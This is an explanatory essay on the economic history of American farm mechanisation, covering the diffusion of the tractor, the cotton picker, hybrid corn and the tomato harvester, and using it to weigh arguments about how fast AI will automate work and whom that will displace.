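# What the history of farm mechanisation suggests about the pace and politics of AI labour automation

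## What farm mechanisation was and why it is compared with AI

Farm mechanisation is the replacement of human or animal labour in farm work by machines. In the industrial countries, most of it took place between about 1830 and 1990. An American farmer in 1820 spent fifty to sixty hours raising twenty bushels of wheat on an acre of land, walking behind a plough, scattering seed by hand, cutting the crop with a sickle and beating out the grain with a flail, a stick hinged to a long handle. By 1930 a farmer with a tractor and a combine harvester could raise the same amount in three to four hours, according to Olmstead's *Agriculture*, the introduction to the farming chapter of *Historical Statistics of the United States*.

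Most of that saving came early. By 1890, wheat growers using horses, wider ploughs, mechanical seeders and threshing machines needed only eight to ten hours an acre, and had already made roughly nine-tenths of the saving they would reach by 1930. Nobody had yet built a successful gasoline tractor. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines reduced the need for farm workers while horses did the pulling, and engines later replaced the horses.

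Writers on AI turn to this history because few other cases are so complete. In 1820, 72% of American workers worked in farming. Between 1% and 2% do now, and government statisticians recorded much of the change as it happened.

### The machines

Olmstead dates the main inventions. *Farms and Farm Structure*, a companion essay by Olmstead and Rhode in the same chapter, describes how those inventions affected farm work. The last was the tomato harvester, which *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, a US Department of Agriculture report (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005), lists among the machines that had become routine by the late 1960s.

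| Machine | Dates in the United States | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Threshing machine | On farms from the 1830s | Separated grain from chaff, so that farmers had less need of a hired man over the winter |
| Reaper | Cyrus McCormick, 1831; patent 1834 | Cut standing grain, which greatly reduced the need for seasonal harvest workers |
| Combine | Hiram Moore and J. Hascall, 1836; commercial models from the 1880s | Cut and threshed grain in one pass |
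| Tractor | John Froelich, 1892; general-purpose model 1924 | Pulled and powered other equipment in place of horses and mules |
| Cotton picker | John Rust, 1928 | Picked cotton with rotating spindles |
| Tomato harvester | Routine by the late 1960s | Gathered the crop in place of hand pickers |

Farm machines could take decades to spread after they were invented. A century passed between the first combine and the late 1930s, when combines harvested about half of American wheat. The early commercial models were enormous. Some had cutting bars forty feet long and needed forty or more draft animals to pull them, so they suited few farms other than the large ranches of the dry West. Manufacturers had to make the machine smaller and more versatile before ordinary grain farmers could use it. Cotton picking mechanised faster once it began. Only 107 picking machines existed in 1945, seventeen years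 after Rust's patent, but by 1968 machines harvested 96% of the American crop.

The order in which crops were mechanised also reflects how easily machines can handle them. Wheat grows in dense, even fields and survives rough handling, while ripe tomatoes bruise. With very few exceptions, farmers around the world still grow fruit and vegetables with little machinery, according to FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency.

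Other countries mechanised on different schedules. British farmers took up tractors in the 1930s. In Japan, France, Germany and several other European countries, the change did not come until about 1955, but then it happened very quickly. Sub-Saharan Africa is the exception in FAO's figures, which run to 2009. The region had 2.8 tractors per thousand hectares of arable land in the 1980s and only 1.3 in the 2000s. Governments there had subsidised machinery and set up public hire centres in the 1960s and 1970s. Most of these schemes failed, for reasons including bad roads, shortages of spare parts and fuel, corruption, and a lack of real demand from farmers. Good tractors had been on sale for decades by then, so their availability alone was not enough to bring about mechanisation.

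### Farming's share of employment

By Olmstead's figures, agriculture employed 38% of the American workforce in 1900, 11% in 1950 and 2.4% in 2000. Dimitri and colleagues put the share at 41% in 1900 and 1.9% in 2000. The latest comparable official figure is 1.2% of all jobs in 2022, or about 2.6 million on-farm jobs, from the Department of Agriculture note *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel, 2023).

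The sources differ because it is hard to say who is a farm worker. The Congressional Research Service's *How Many People Work in Agriculture in the United States?* (2025) compares the official counts. The 2022 agricultural census counted 3.2 million self-employed farmers and ranchers, but a household survey put the 2023 average at 698,000. The census includes hobby farmers, largely retired people and people whose main job is elsewhere, whereas the household survey classifies people by their main job. These differences do not change the long-term trend, but they mean that any figure for "today" is accurate only to within a percentage point or so.

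For about a century, American farming shrank relative to the rest of the economy but not in absolute terms. Between 1880 and 1910 the farm population grew from 22 million to 32 million, but its share of the national population fell from 44% to 35% because the rest of the economy was growing faster. The farm population then stayed between 30.5 and 32.5 million until 1940. The mass departure came afterwards, when more than 15 million people left farming between 1945 and 1960 (all figures from Olmstead and Rhode). Reading the falling employment share as a record of lost jobs therefore dates the losses decades too early.

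Some of the work also moved off the farm. Farmers once grew most of their own food and the feed for the animals that pulled their ploughs, and they now buy groceries, fuel and machines. Kassel puts all jobs in farming, food and related industries at 22.1 million, of which 12.7 million are in restaurants and other food services. The number of farm employees seems to have stopped falling for now. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Employment in U.S. agriculture grew 10 percent between 2010 and 2024* reports a modest rise in wage and salary jobs.

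### The terms

An *adoption curve* plots over time the share of possible users, or of the work, that has switched to a new technology. The curve for the combine in American wheat rose from about 50% of the acreage in the late 1930s to more than 75% in 1945 and almost 95% in 1950.

The *10–90 lag* is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its market. For the milking machine, by a rough estimate, it was about 25 years at most. American farmers still milked perhaps 90% of their cows by hand on the eve of the Second World War, but machines milked half the cows by 1950 and nearly all those in commercial herds by the mid-1960s. The lag excludes the roughly 35 years the machine took to reach 10% after manufacturers introduced the successful type in 1905. Because this early period can differ greatly between technologies with the same lag, a forecaster who borrows the lag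 has to estimate separately when the new technology will reach 10%.

*Displacement* is the loss of work by people whose tasks a machine takes over, such as the hired man a farmer no longer kept through the winter once a machine did the threshing. Economists often measure it in hours. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimated that by 1960 the tractor was saving American farms the labour of about 1.7 million full-time workers a year. A good part of that saving was time farmers and their families had spent looking after horses, so the figure is not a count of dismissals.

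Workers leave farming because of *push*, when they lose their farm work, or *pull*, when better work draws them elsewhere. A cotton sharecropper, who worked a landowner's plot in return for part of the crop, was pushed out when the owner bought a tractor or a picking machine and no longer needed tenants. A farmer's daughter who left for a better-paid job in town was pulled away. The two are hard to separate in the statistics. The number of Southern sharecroppers fell from 776,000 in 1930 to 121,000 in 1959, while landowners bought machines, farmers planted less cotton and cities offered better work. The Depression showed how much movement off farms depended on jobs elsewhere. Between 1931 and 1933, after much urban employment had disappeared, about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them.

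The distinction matters for judging who was harmed. A worker who leaves for a better job gains, but one forced out by a machine may not find work as good. The employment share is the same in both cases.

### Two opposite lessons for AI

Current AI systems work mainly on computers, and many of their abilities there are new. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the testing organisation METR, rated models on tasks whose difficulty was measured by how long people took to do them. In METR's earlier results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new report found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at work that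 calls for judgement than at coding. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which used a single programming task, participants with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one. Ordinary professional work is harder for the models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

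What such systems will do to employment is in dispute, and people on both sides of the dispute cite the farm.

One side takes the tractor as its example. Although it was an excellent machine, it took decades to replace the horse, and the people who left the land mostly found other work. On this view, AI will also spread slowly, however well it performs in tests, and workers will have time to find other work. The title of Human Progress' *AI, Tractors, and the Slow Diffusion of Labor-Saving Devices* (2024) summarises the argument. In *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024) make a broader version of this argument from the history of technology. They hold that putting a technology to use takes decades of further invention and policy choices, that machines tend to replace tasks rather than whole jobs, and that past technology has not caused mass unemployment.

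All six of them worked for Google or its parent company Alphabet, which sells AI, and they wrote in January 2024, when the models were far weaker. The date matters less than it might seem, because if the delay comes from reorganising firms and training people, a better model shortens it only in part. They also say the future need not resemble the past in every respect, and they name displacement and wider income inequality as risks.

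The other side of the debate compares workers with horses. American farms had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960. Better ploughs and reapers had kept horses busy for generations, but the tractor could do nearly all their farm work at a lower cost, and the animals did not move into other work. Those who make this comparison conclude that a whole class of workers can become unnecessary, even after a long record of finding new work. People would be in the same position if AI and robots together could do any job an employer might hire a person for, at a lower cost.

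Tractors spread slowly but eventually replaced nearly all farm horses, so a gradual change can still end in almost total replacement. The main disagreement about what this implies for AI is over the range of tasks a machine can do. The mechanical cotton picker could pick cotton, but the workers it replaced could still drive trucks, work in factories or look after children. Farm horses had few such alternatives. Ben-Ishai and colleagues themselves stress that AI applies to tasks in most occupations, which makes the comparison between workers and horses hard to dismiss. They also observe that robots have advanced more slowly than software, which leaves a good deal of physical work to people for now.

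The comparison raises questions about how fast AI will spread through the economy and whether the things that held back farm machines also hold back software. It also raises questions about who loses, whether they find work as good as what they had, who resists, and whether resistance changes anything. Farm machines had organised opponents, among them the Horse Association of America, which blamed the tractor for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s.

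Farm mechanisation also raised the question of who has the right to decide how farming changes. Under the Hatch Act of 1887, the US federal government gives states money for agricultural experiments, so taxpayers have long helped pay for changes in farming that put some of them out of work. In California, a dispute over public research on the tomato harvester went to court. The dispute was about legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected by a development have good reason to accept it as rightful, however much it adds to total output.

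## Why the tractor took decades to replace the horse

American manufacturers began selling gasoline tractors in 1902, but farmers were using only about 1,000 of them in 1910, according to *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012). The early machines weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and could do little except thresh grain and plough hard, dry ground. Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first small tractor to succeed, and in January 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. Even so, fewer than a quarter of American farms had a tractor in 1940.

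Olmstead and Rhode compiled the figures below from the farm census and from estimates of the pulling power of horses and tractors. Their 1920 figure for farms with animals is an extrapolation.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 79.9% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 71.5% | 65% |
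| 1950 | 46.9% | 54.0% | 88% |
| 1959 (farms), 1960 (horsepower) | 72.3% | 30.6% | 97% |
| 1969 | 80.8% | 20.0% | – |

Tractors supplied half of all farm horsepower by about 1934, but it took until about 1951 for half of farms to have one. Both dates are linear interpolations between censuses.

Most of the gap between the share of farms with tractors and the tractors' share of horsepower arises because a count of farms gives a smallholding the same weight as a large wheat farm. If one farm in ten buys a 20-horsepower tractor and the other nine each keep two horses, at one horsepower per horse, only 10% of the farms have a tractor, but it supplies 20 of the 38 horsepower, or just over half. The real pattern was similar. In 1940 more than three-quarters of farms with output worth $6,000 to $9,999 had a tractor, while very few of the smallest did. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi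 combined, 3.6% of farms had tractors, and those tractors supplied 31% of the horsepower.

About a quarter of farms in 1940 had neither a tractor nor a draft animal. Many of them probably hired a contractor or a neighbour with a tractor, so they appear as non-adopters in the farm count although a tractor may have ploughed their land.

At first, tractors also added to animal power more than they replaced it. Total farm horsepower roughly doubled between 1910 and 1940, while animal power fell by only about 30%. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still had horses or mules, and only 4.5% of all farms relied on tractors alone.

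Measured by horsepower, the tractor took about 33 years, from 1920 to the early 1950s, to go from 10% to 90% adoption. That is long but not extraordinary. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite a survey of 265 innovations in which this usually took between 15 and 30 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and hybrid corn between 4 and 12. Economists have argued about whether farmers were slow to buy a machine that would have paid for itself, or whether for most of them it did not yet pay.

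### Threshold size

The oldest answer is that most farms were too small. The economic historian Paul David worked out the argument in 1966 for the reaper, and others later applied it to the tractor. A tractor costs a good deal to own however little its owner uses it, but it works each extra acre cheaply. Horses, on the usual accounting, cost less to keep and more per acre. The threshold size is the acreage at which the two total costs are equal:

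threshold size = (difference in fixed cost) / (difference in cost per acre)

In an invented example, a tractor costs $300 a year plus $1 an acre, and horses cost $100 a year plus $3 an acre. The two cost the same at (300 − 100) / (3 − 1) = 100 acres. A 50-acre farm would spend $250 on horses or $350 on a tractor, while a 200-acre farm would spend $700 on horses or $500 on a tractor. Adoption spreads as farms grow past the 100-acre threshold, or as cheaper tractors and more expensive labour lower it.

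The threshold does not fully explain why farmers were slow to buy tractors. Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, estimated from the cost savings that nearly twice as many farmers in the Corn Belt, the maize-growing region around Iowa and Illinois, should have bought tractors in the 1920s as did. Her threshold for 1929 was 100 acres, and about half of the farms above it had no tractor.

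Clarke (1992), in *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture*, attributes the delay to money and risk. Farmers could feed horses from their own land, but a tractor required cash for fuel and loan payments even when crop prices fell. Lenders in the 1920s, apart from the Federal Land Banks, also rarely wrote farm loans of ten years or more, and farmers paid about 6% interest. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration set up the Commodity Credit Corporation, whose crop loans worked as a minimum price, and the Farm Credit Administration, which oversaw federal lending. The Land Banks came to offer loans at 3.5% to 4% over 30 to 40 years. The share of Corn Belt farmers who owned tractors rose from 25% to 40% during the Depression, when one would expect farmers to have stopped buying machinery.

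Her argument depends on the 100-acre line, and the method used to calculate such lines has serious weaknesses, several of which Olmstead and Rhode describe. Economists disagree about whether horses or tractors had the higher fixed cost. Horses eat all year whether or not they work, so some writers thought tractors saved fixed costs. On that view, small farms should have bought tractors first, but large farms did.

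Most studies also found only small cost differences between horses and tractors, and because the formula divides by that difference, small changes in it can move the threshold a lot. In the illustration above, if the tractor saved $1 an acre instead of $2, the threshold would rise from 100 acres to 200. Timing is a further problem, because a two-horse team might plough an acre for less than a small tractor but still fail to finish before the season ended. A family that could work more land with a tractor might therefore earn more even if each acre cost more to plough.

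Farm size also changed as farmers adopted tractors. In a 1916 study of Illinois, about a third of the farmers who found their tractors profitable had added land, about 120 acres on average. In the Dakotas, 44% of adopters had done so. Olmstead and Rhode estimated both effects together from state data for 1920 to 1959, and found that larger farms led to more tractors and that more tractors led to larger farms, though this second effect was somewhat weaker. A threshold model takes farm size as given, so it misses the effect of tractors on farm size.

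Farmers could also share the machine. Between 1905 and 1909, about 44% of the ploughing by gasoline tractors in the western United States and Canada was custom work, in which the owner ploughed other people's land for a fee. In studies from 1915 to 1922, 40% or more of tractors did some custom work. Owners with small farms were the most likely to offer it, because it spread the tractor's fixed cost over more acres than they farmed.

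These objections cast doubt on the count of farmers who "should" have bought a tractor, but they do not show that farmers chose well. In *The Diffusion of Tractor Technology*, Martini and Silberberg (2006) argue that they did. They modelled Iowa farms between the wars task by task and put a value on the farmer's own time. By their figures, the seemingly slow adoption maximised farmers' wealth. Farmers bought tractors widely only after manufacturers improved the implements that tractors pulled, which happened late in the period.

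### Wages and the quality of tractors

Economists usually explain slow adoption by frictions such as poor credit, the time it takes to learn a new method, or the need to buy a whole machine at once. Manuelli and Seshadri built a model without any of these frictions to see how fast tractors would have spread.

In the model, a representative farmer chooses the mix of land, labour, horses and tractors that maximises profit each year. The farmer can rent any amount of each, so nobody needs to own a whole tractor and there is no threshold farm size for using one. The model uses actual tractor, horse and crop prices, farm wages, interest rates, running costs and depreciation from 1910 to 1960.

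Tractor prices alone cannot explain the timing. The real price of a tractor was about the same in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s, when far fewer farmers were buying, but tractors had improved. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated quality from the prices and characteristics of almost every tractor model sold between 1919 and 1955, and their quality index more than doubled over that period.

Wages also mattered. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. A team of horses needs a lot of human work, and there are few ways to reduce it. The elasticity of substitution is roughly the percentage by which users shift from one input to another when their relative cost changes by 1%. In the model, it is 1.1 between horses and labour, 1.7 between tractors and labour, and about 5.5 between the services of horses and those of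 tractors, which makes the last two close substitutes. When wages rose, farming with horses became relatively expensive, and the farmer in the model readily switched to tractors.

The model's tractor numbers follow the real S-shaped curve closely. Part of that fit is built in, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose the parameters to match the stocks of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity so that farm output matched the actual figure every year. The path between those two dates is a better test. The model also reproduces farm employment and land prices fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.67, though it was not fitted to either. It does worse on horses, whose numbers fall much faster after 1940 in the model than they did on farms.

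Manuelli and Seshadri then changed one input at a time. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, the model's predictions fall far short in every decade, especially after 1940. They nonetheless name wages as the more important influence. They conclude that the pace of adoption is not evidence that anything was holding farmers back.

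The model shows that frictions are not needed to reproduce the national curve, but it does not show that there were none. It also takes improvements to the tractor as given, so it does not explain any delay in developing or manufacturing them. Because it has a single representative farmer, it cannot explain why tractors became common in some places a decade before others.

### The tasks a tractor could do

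Economists had mostly studied how many people used the tractor, but in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross (2017) studied its scope, the range of tasks it could do.

Early tractors were good at ploughing and could pull a mower or a reaper, but their heavy steel wheels and low clearance made them useless for cultivating corn or cotton. Cultivating means weeding between rows of growing plants, and the tractors crushed the plants. A 1922 study found that an ordinary tractor could do 77% of the field operations in growing common grains, but only 38% in row crops.

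The same study explains why this mattered so much. A corn farmer needed four to six horses for the jobs the tractor could not do, and could work the entire farm with five or six. A farmer who bought a tractor therefore got rid of one or two horses at most and still had to feed the rest. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* makes a similar point about wheat. Ploughing took about 60% of the year's power, and farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for that. A machine that only ploughed was worth buying if it cost less than those extra horses, while one that did all the work was worth the cost of the whole team.

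The general-purpose tractor arrived in 1925, when International Harvester put its Farmall on general sale. It stood high off the ground, had adjustable wheels to fit between crop rows, and could drive implements directly from its engine. According to manufacturers' serial numbers, the older design accounted for 96% of the tractors that four leading makers built from 1917 to 1928, while the general-purpose design accounted for more than 85% of those they built from 1933 to 1940.

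Gross used this change to compare about 1,000 Midwestern counties by the shares of their farmland in wheat and corn in 1925. Soil and climate largely determine which crops a county grows, so tractors are unlikely to have caused the differences in crop mix. Between 1925 and 1930, each extra percentage point of farmland in wheat was associated with an extra 0.4 points in the share of farms with a tractor, while the share in corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up.

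The pattern held after Gross allowed for farm size, mortgage debt and interest rates, distance from dealers, New Deal spending, the Dust Bowl and the arrival of hybrid corn. Corn-picking machines do not explain it either, since only about a tenth of Iowa farms had one in 1940, when more than half had a tractor. The most direct evidence is the age of the tractors. In 1940, tractor owners in wheat counties were much more likely to have a model built before 1930, while those in corn counties were much more likely to have one built after 1935.

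Gross estimates that if tractors had spread through corn country as fast as through wheat country, the share of Midwestern farms with one would have been about a quarter higher in 1930 but almost the same by 1940. On these figures, the limited range of tasks tractors could do delayed adoption in the Corn Belt by some years, much less than the whole delay.

The idea of a tractor like the Farmall was common talk in the industry at the end of the 1910s, but International Harvester put little money into it. In 1921 its executives voted to stop funding the project, which survived only because the company's president had set money aside. Ford had no such project. Gross suggests that a maker does best to start with jobs for which implements already exist, as they did for ploughing and harvesting grain. Much of the gain from a more versatile tractor goes to the firms that sell new implements for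 it, so the maker has too little reason to spend on versatility. If that is right, the delay came partly from frictions after all, on the manufacturer's side rather than the farmer's.

Drawing on the work of the economist Warren Whatley, Gross attributes the South's slow adoption of tractors to the cotton harvest rather than to the tractor's scope. General-purpose tractors were on sale across the South, and farmers in Texas and Oklahoma bought them in the 1930s, but farmers in the rest of the cotton country mostly did not. Cotton was still picked by hand, which made picking a bottleneck task, one not yet mechanised that keeps workers needed although machines could do the tasks around it. Texas growers could hire migrants for the harvest, while plantation owners further east kept pickers by giving them year-long contracts as tenants or sharecroppers. Those families were there in spring whether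 or not the owner had a tractor, so using one for spring work saved the owner very little.

### Old horses and new tractors

Horses stayed for years even on farms where tractors could work, partly because farmers kept them for tasks the tractor could not yet do. Olmstead and Rhode attribute the rest of the delay to the market for horses.

A horse can work for years, and most of the cost of producing it has been spent by the time it starts. When demand falls, the price of existing horses drops until someone finds them worth using. In real terms, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half of what it had been worth in 1915. Tractors also raised farm output and freed land that had grown fodder, which lowered crop prices and made horses cheaper to feed. Each tractor sold therefore made the remaining horses slightly more competitive. Anyone comparing costs in a given year would find horses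 and tractors nearly level, as repeated studies did.

This effect was strong in the South. Only 1.3% of farms in the four states from Kentucky to Mississippi had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had halved since 1920 as northern farms and cities got rid of their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to southern buyers, to keep them off the local market.

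The number of horses at work is a poor guide to what farmers expected, and the number they chose to breed is a better one. Olmstead and Rhode divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one to the age of three. This ratio is a version of Tobin's q, the market price of an asset divided by the cost of replacing it. If a horse costs $100 to raise and sells for $80, the ratio is 0.8 and breeding one loses money, but a farmer who already owns one may as well go on using it.

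Breeders behaved much as this predicts. A lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of foals per horse by roughly 7% to 9%. Breeding dropped sharply in the late 1910s and early 1920s. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds by the mid-1920s. The Department of Agriculture warned in 1931 that breeders were producing only half the foals needed to maintain the stock. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

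By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15% to 30% of new farm power in most years, but in 1930 animals still supplied 60% of all farm horsepower and 80% of farms still had them. The switch in what farmers bought and bred came about twenty-five years before half of farms had stopped keeping horses, when fewer than one farm in ten had a tractor. After that, the remaining animals mostly worked until they died. In 1940 only about 6% of the horses and mules that left the farm population went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, partly because farmers were fond of them.

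### Horse prices, credit and what is left over

Researchers disagree about how much cheap horses delayed the tractor. When Manuelli and Seshadri held horse prices at their 1910 level in their model, adoption hardly changed. They point out that the price of the animal was a small part of the cost of farming with horses. But Olmstead and Rhode argue that tractors made horses cheaper to feed as well as to buy, and feed was the larger expense. Manuelli and Seshadri's test fixes only the price of the horse, so it does not remove the effect of cheaper feed. Cheap horses probably mattered less nationally than Olmstead and Rhode suggest, and rather more in the South, where their evidence is strongest.

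The role of credit is harder to settle. Gross doubts that lack of money held back tractor adoption in the Corn Belt. Farmers in the Dakotas led the country in buying tractors during the 1920s, when wheat prices had collapsed and foreclosures were widespread. By 1930, about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25% had a tractor, even though both Ford and International Harvester offered credit to tractor customers.

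The evidence on the other side comes from *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, a conference draft by Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen (2005), which compares tractor growth with New Deal spending and lending in 3,018 counties. The government lent more where farming was in trouble, and farmers in trouble buy fewer tractors, so a simple comparison, which shows almost no link between farm loans and tractors, would hide a real effect. To get round this, the paper uses differences in lending that had little to do with local farming, such as those due to which congressmen sat on key committees. An extra dollar of farm loans per rural farm resident then went with about 0.5% more growth in tractor numbers over the decade. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the estimate nearly doubled after allowing for farm size and tenancy.

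These findings are compatible if they answer different questions. Cheaper loans could have brought forward tractor purchases across the country in the 1930s without being the reason that corn farmers trailed wheat farmers in the 1920s. Gross explains that earlier lag better, because a corn farmer with plenty of credit still could not have bought a tractor that cultivated corn. Gross's explanation also weakens Clarke's case, since the jump in Corn Belt ownership that she credits to the New Deal came just as general-purpose tractors took over the market.

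Nearly all of these writers agree that the tractor improved greatly between 1920 and 1940, and that this improvement set much of the pace of adoption. White lists a power lift in 1927, which saved the farmer from raising the implement by hand at every turn, rubber tyres in 1932, and a smaller general-purpose model in 1934 for farms with a single horse or mule. The basic design settled only around 1938. The regressions by Olmstead and Rhode are consistent with this account. Between 1920 and 1960, growing farm size explains about 8% of the rise in the log odds that a farm had a tractor, and cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages explain another 22%. Year effects, which capture changes common to all the states, account for the remaining 70% or so. Better machines are probably the largest part of that, but it also includes the spread of knowledge and easier federal credit, and state averages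 cannot separate the three.

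## Why harvesting machines spread faster than the tractor

The tractor spread slowly even by the standards of farming. According to *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008), American growers took about 16 years to go from picking 10% of their cotton by machine to picking 90%, about half the 33 years the tractor took. California's tomato growers made the same change in under four years. Hybrid corn, a seed rather than a machine, took between 4 and 13 years depending on the state.

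A hybrid is a cross between separately inbred lines of corn, and it yields more than ordinary varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, collected the share of each state's corn acreage planted with hybrid seed and fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to it:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share in year t, K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, b sets how steeply the curve rises, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Rearranging gives ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt. The left side equals −ln 9 when a state reaches 10% of its ceiling and +ln 9 at 90%, so the 10–90 lag is 2 ln 9 / b, or about 4.4 / b. Iowa's b of 1.02 gives a lag of a little over four years, and Tennessee's 0.34 gives about thirteen. Tennessee's ceiling was also lower, at 80% of acreage compared with 100% in Iowa.

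The tomato lag below is an interpolation between the yearly figures in Runsten and LeVeen (1981), in *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture*.

| Technology and place | Year it reached 10% | 10–90 lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor, share of US farm horsepower | about 1920 | 33 |
| Cotton picker, United States | 1951 | 16 |
| Cotton picker, West | 1951 | 11 |
| Cotton picker, Delta states | 1953 | 14 |
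| Cotton picker, Southeast | 1960 | 9 |
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | about 1936 | 4 |
| Hybrid corn, Tennessee | about 1943 | 13 |
| Tomato harvester, California | 1964–65 | about 3.5 |

The Delta states here are Missouri, Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana. Cotton's national lag is longer than the lag in any of the three regions because the regions started at different times. The Southeast started nine years after the West but took the least time to finish.

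### Long invention before quick adoption

Inventors had been working on a cotton picker since at least 1850, when the first was patented. International Harvester, the maker of the Farmall tractor, began commercial production only in 1948. Its machine used moistened, barbed, rotating spindles to pull cotton from the plant, much as a hand picker would.

A 10–90 lag, the time a machine takes to go from 10% to 90% adoption, leaves out the earlier years of failure. Tractor makers did much of their experimenting while farmers were already buying, so the tractor's lag includes a good deal of product development. Part of the difference in speed therefore comes from when the count starts. Counted from the first patent, cotton picking took more than a century to mechanise. A working cotton picker also did the whole of one job, whereas the tractor took over the horse's jobs a few at a time.

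Mechanical pickers spread faster than the people selling them expected. In 1947 International Harvester estimated that it could sell 7,113 in total. It raised the estimate to more than 21,000 in 1951 and 44,480 in 1953. By 1963 it had sold over 24,000 in the United States, with mechanisation still far from complete. Government experts also underestimated adoption, judging that Arkansas growers could pick 10% of their 1955 crop by machine when the growers went on to pick 25%.

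Hybrid corn also took a long time to reach farmers. The geneticist G. H. Shull proposed crossing inbred lines in 1908, and Donald Jones found a practical way to produce the seed in 1918, but farmers could not buy experiment-station hybrids in commercial quantities until 1933. Iowa's farmers then planted hybrids on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940.

Breeders had to develop separate corn hybrids for each region, because a hybrid suited to Iowa's growing season fails in Georgia. Seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the most profit, and Southern experiment stations produced few important hybrids until the mid-1940s. Georgia did not reach 10% of its eventual level of adoption until 1948. Griliches warns against blaming Southern farmers for that delay, since for most of it they had no good seed to buy.

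Griliches (1960) argues in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that once hybrid seed was available, its profitability largely determined how fast farmers adopted it. Hybrids yielded roughly 15% to 20% more than older varieties almost everywhere. A 20% gain adds ten bushels an acre on land that yields fifty, but only four on land that yields twenty, and farmers on the better land switched faster. Farmers could also test hybrids at little risk by planting a few acres, and almost none planted all their corn with hybrids the first time. A farmer can't buy part of a tractor to test it, although hiring a neighbour's gives him a roughly similar trial.

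Griliches could not fully separate the effect of profit from the effects of education and wealth, because poor corn land and poor farmers tended to be in the same places. But farmers on the western edge of the Corn Belt also adopted slowly, and they were not especially poor. Their yields were low and unreliable, which suggests that profit mattered apart from wealth.

### Changing the crop to suit the machine

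Driving a cotton picker down a row costs about the same whether the plants bear heavily or not, so the cost of picking each pound falls as yields rise. American yields rose from an average of 273 pounds of lint (the cleaned fibre) an acre in 1945–49 to 475 pounds in 1960–64. Farmers had better seed and more fertiliser, and they concentrated on their best land when the government limited cotton acreage.

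Public money paid for part of the shift to machine harvesting. In 1946 Congress funded a project to adapt every stage of cotton growing to mechanical pickers. Cotton gins, which separate the fibre from the seed, also needed new equipment, because machine-picked cotton arrived wetter and with more debris. State experiment stations tested the pickers under local conditions, and county agents showed farmers how to use them.

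Heinicke and Grove compared twelve states from 1949 to 1964. In their regressions, a 4% fall in the cost of machine picking, about the average yearly decline, went with an increase of nearly two percentage points in the share of cotton picked by machine. The share actually rose by an average of 4.3 points a year, so falling machine costs explain a large part of the increase but not all of it. The estimate loses statistical significance when they compare year-to-year changes instead of levels.

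The West adopted harvesting machines earlier because of its climate and land. Yields there were almost double those of the Southeast, fields were large and flat, and less rain at harvest time let a mechanical picker work about four times as many hours in a season.

Heinicke and Grove doubt the older explanation that paternalism, racial discrimination and attachment to tradition did much to slow the South's adoption of the picker once it was on sale. The Delta and the Southeast had similar social institutions, yet the Delta started only two years after the West, while the Southeast started seven years after the Delta. However, this contrast depends on defining a region's start as 10%. If the threshold is 20%, both gaps are about four years.

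The explanation for the Southeast's rapid adoption is firmer. When its yields made the picker profitable, growers could copy methods that others had worked out, and the gins were ready. Growers also had tractors by then, and some pickers were mounted on tractors. The share of farms with a tractor in the South Atlantic states rose from 5.6% in 1940 to 55.8% in 1959, according to census figures that Olmstead and Rhode compiled. However, Heinicke and Grove accept that Southern institutions may have delayed the picker's invention.

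The tomato needed more drastic changes. Hand pickers went through a field three to six times, taking only the ripe fruit. A machine that cuts the whole plant can harvest a field only once, so nearly all the fruit has to be ripe on the same day and tough enough to survive being shaken off the vine. In the 1940s Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, began working on such a tomato. In 1949 he showed his progress to the university's agricultural engineers, who drew up a design for a harvester but concluded that the plant needed far more work. Breeding took most of the next ten years.

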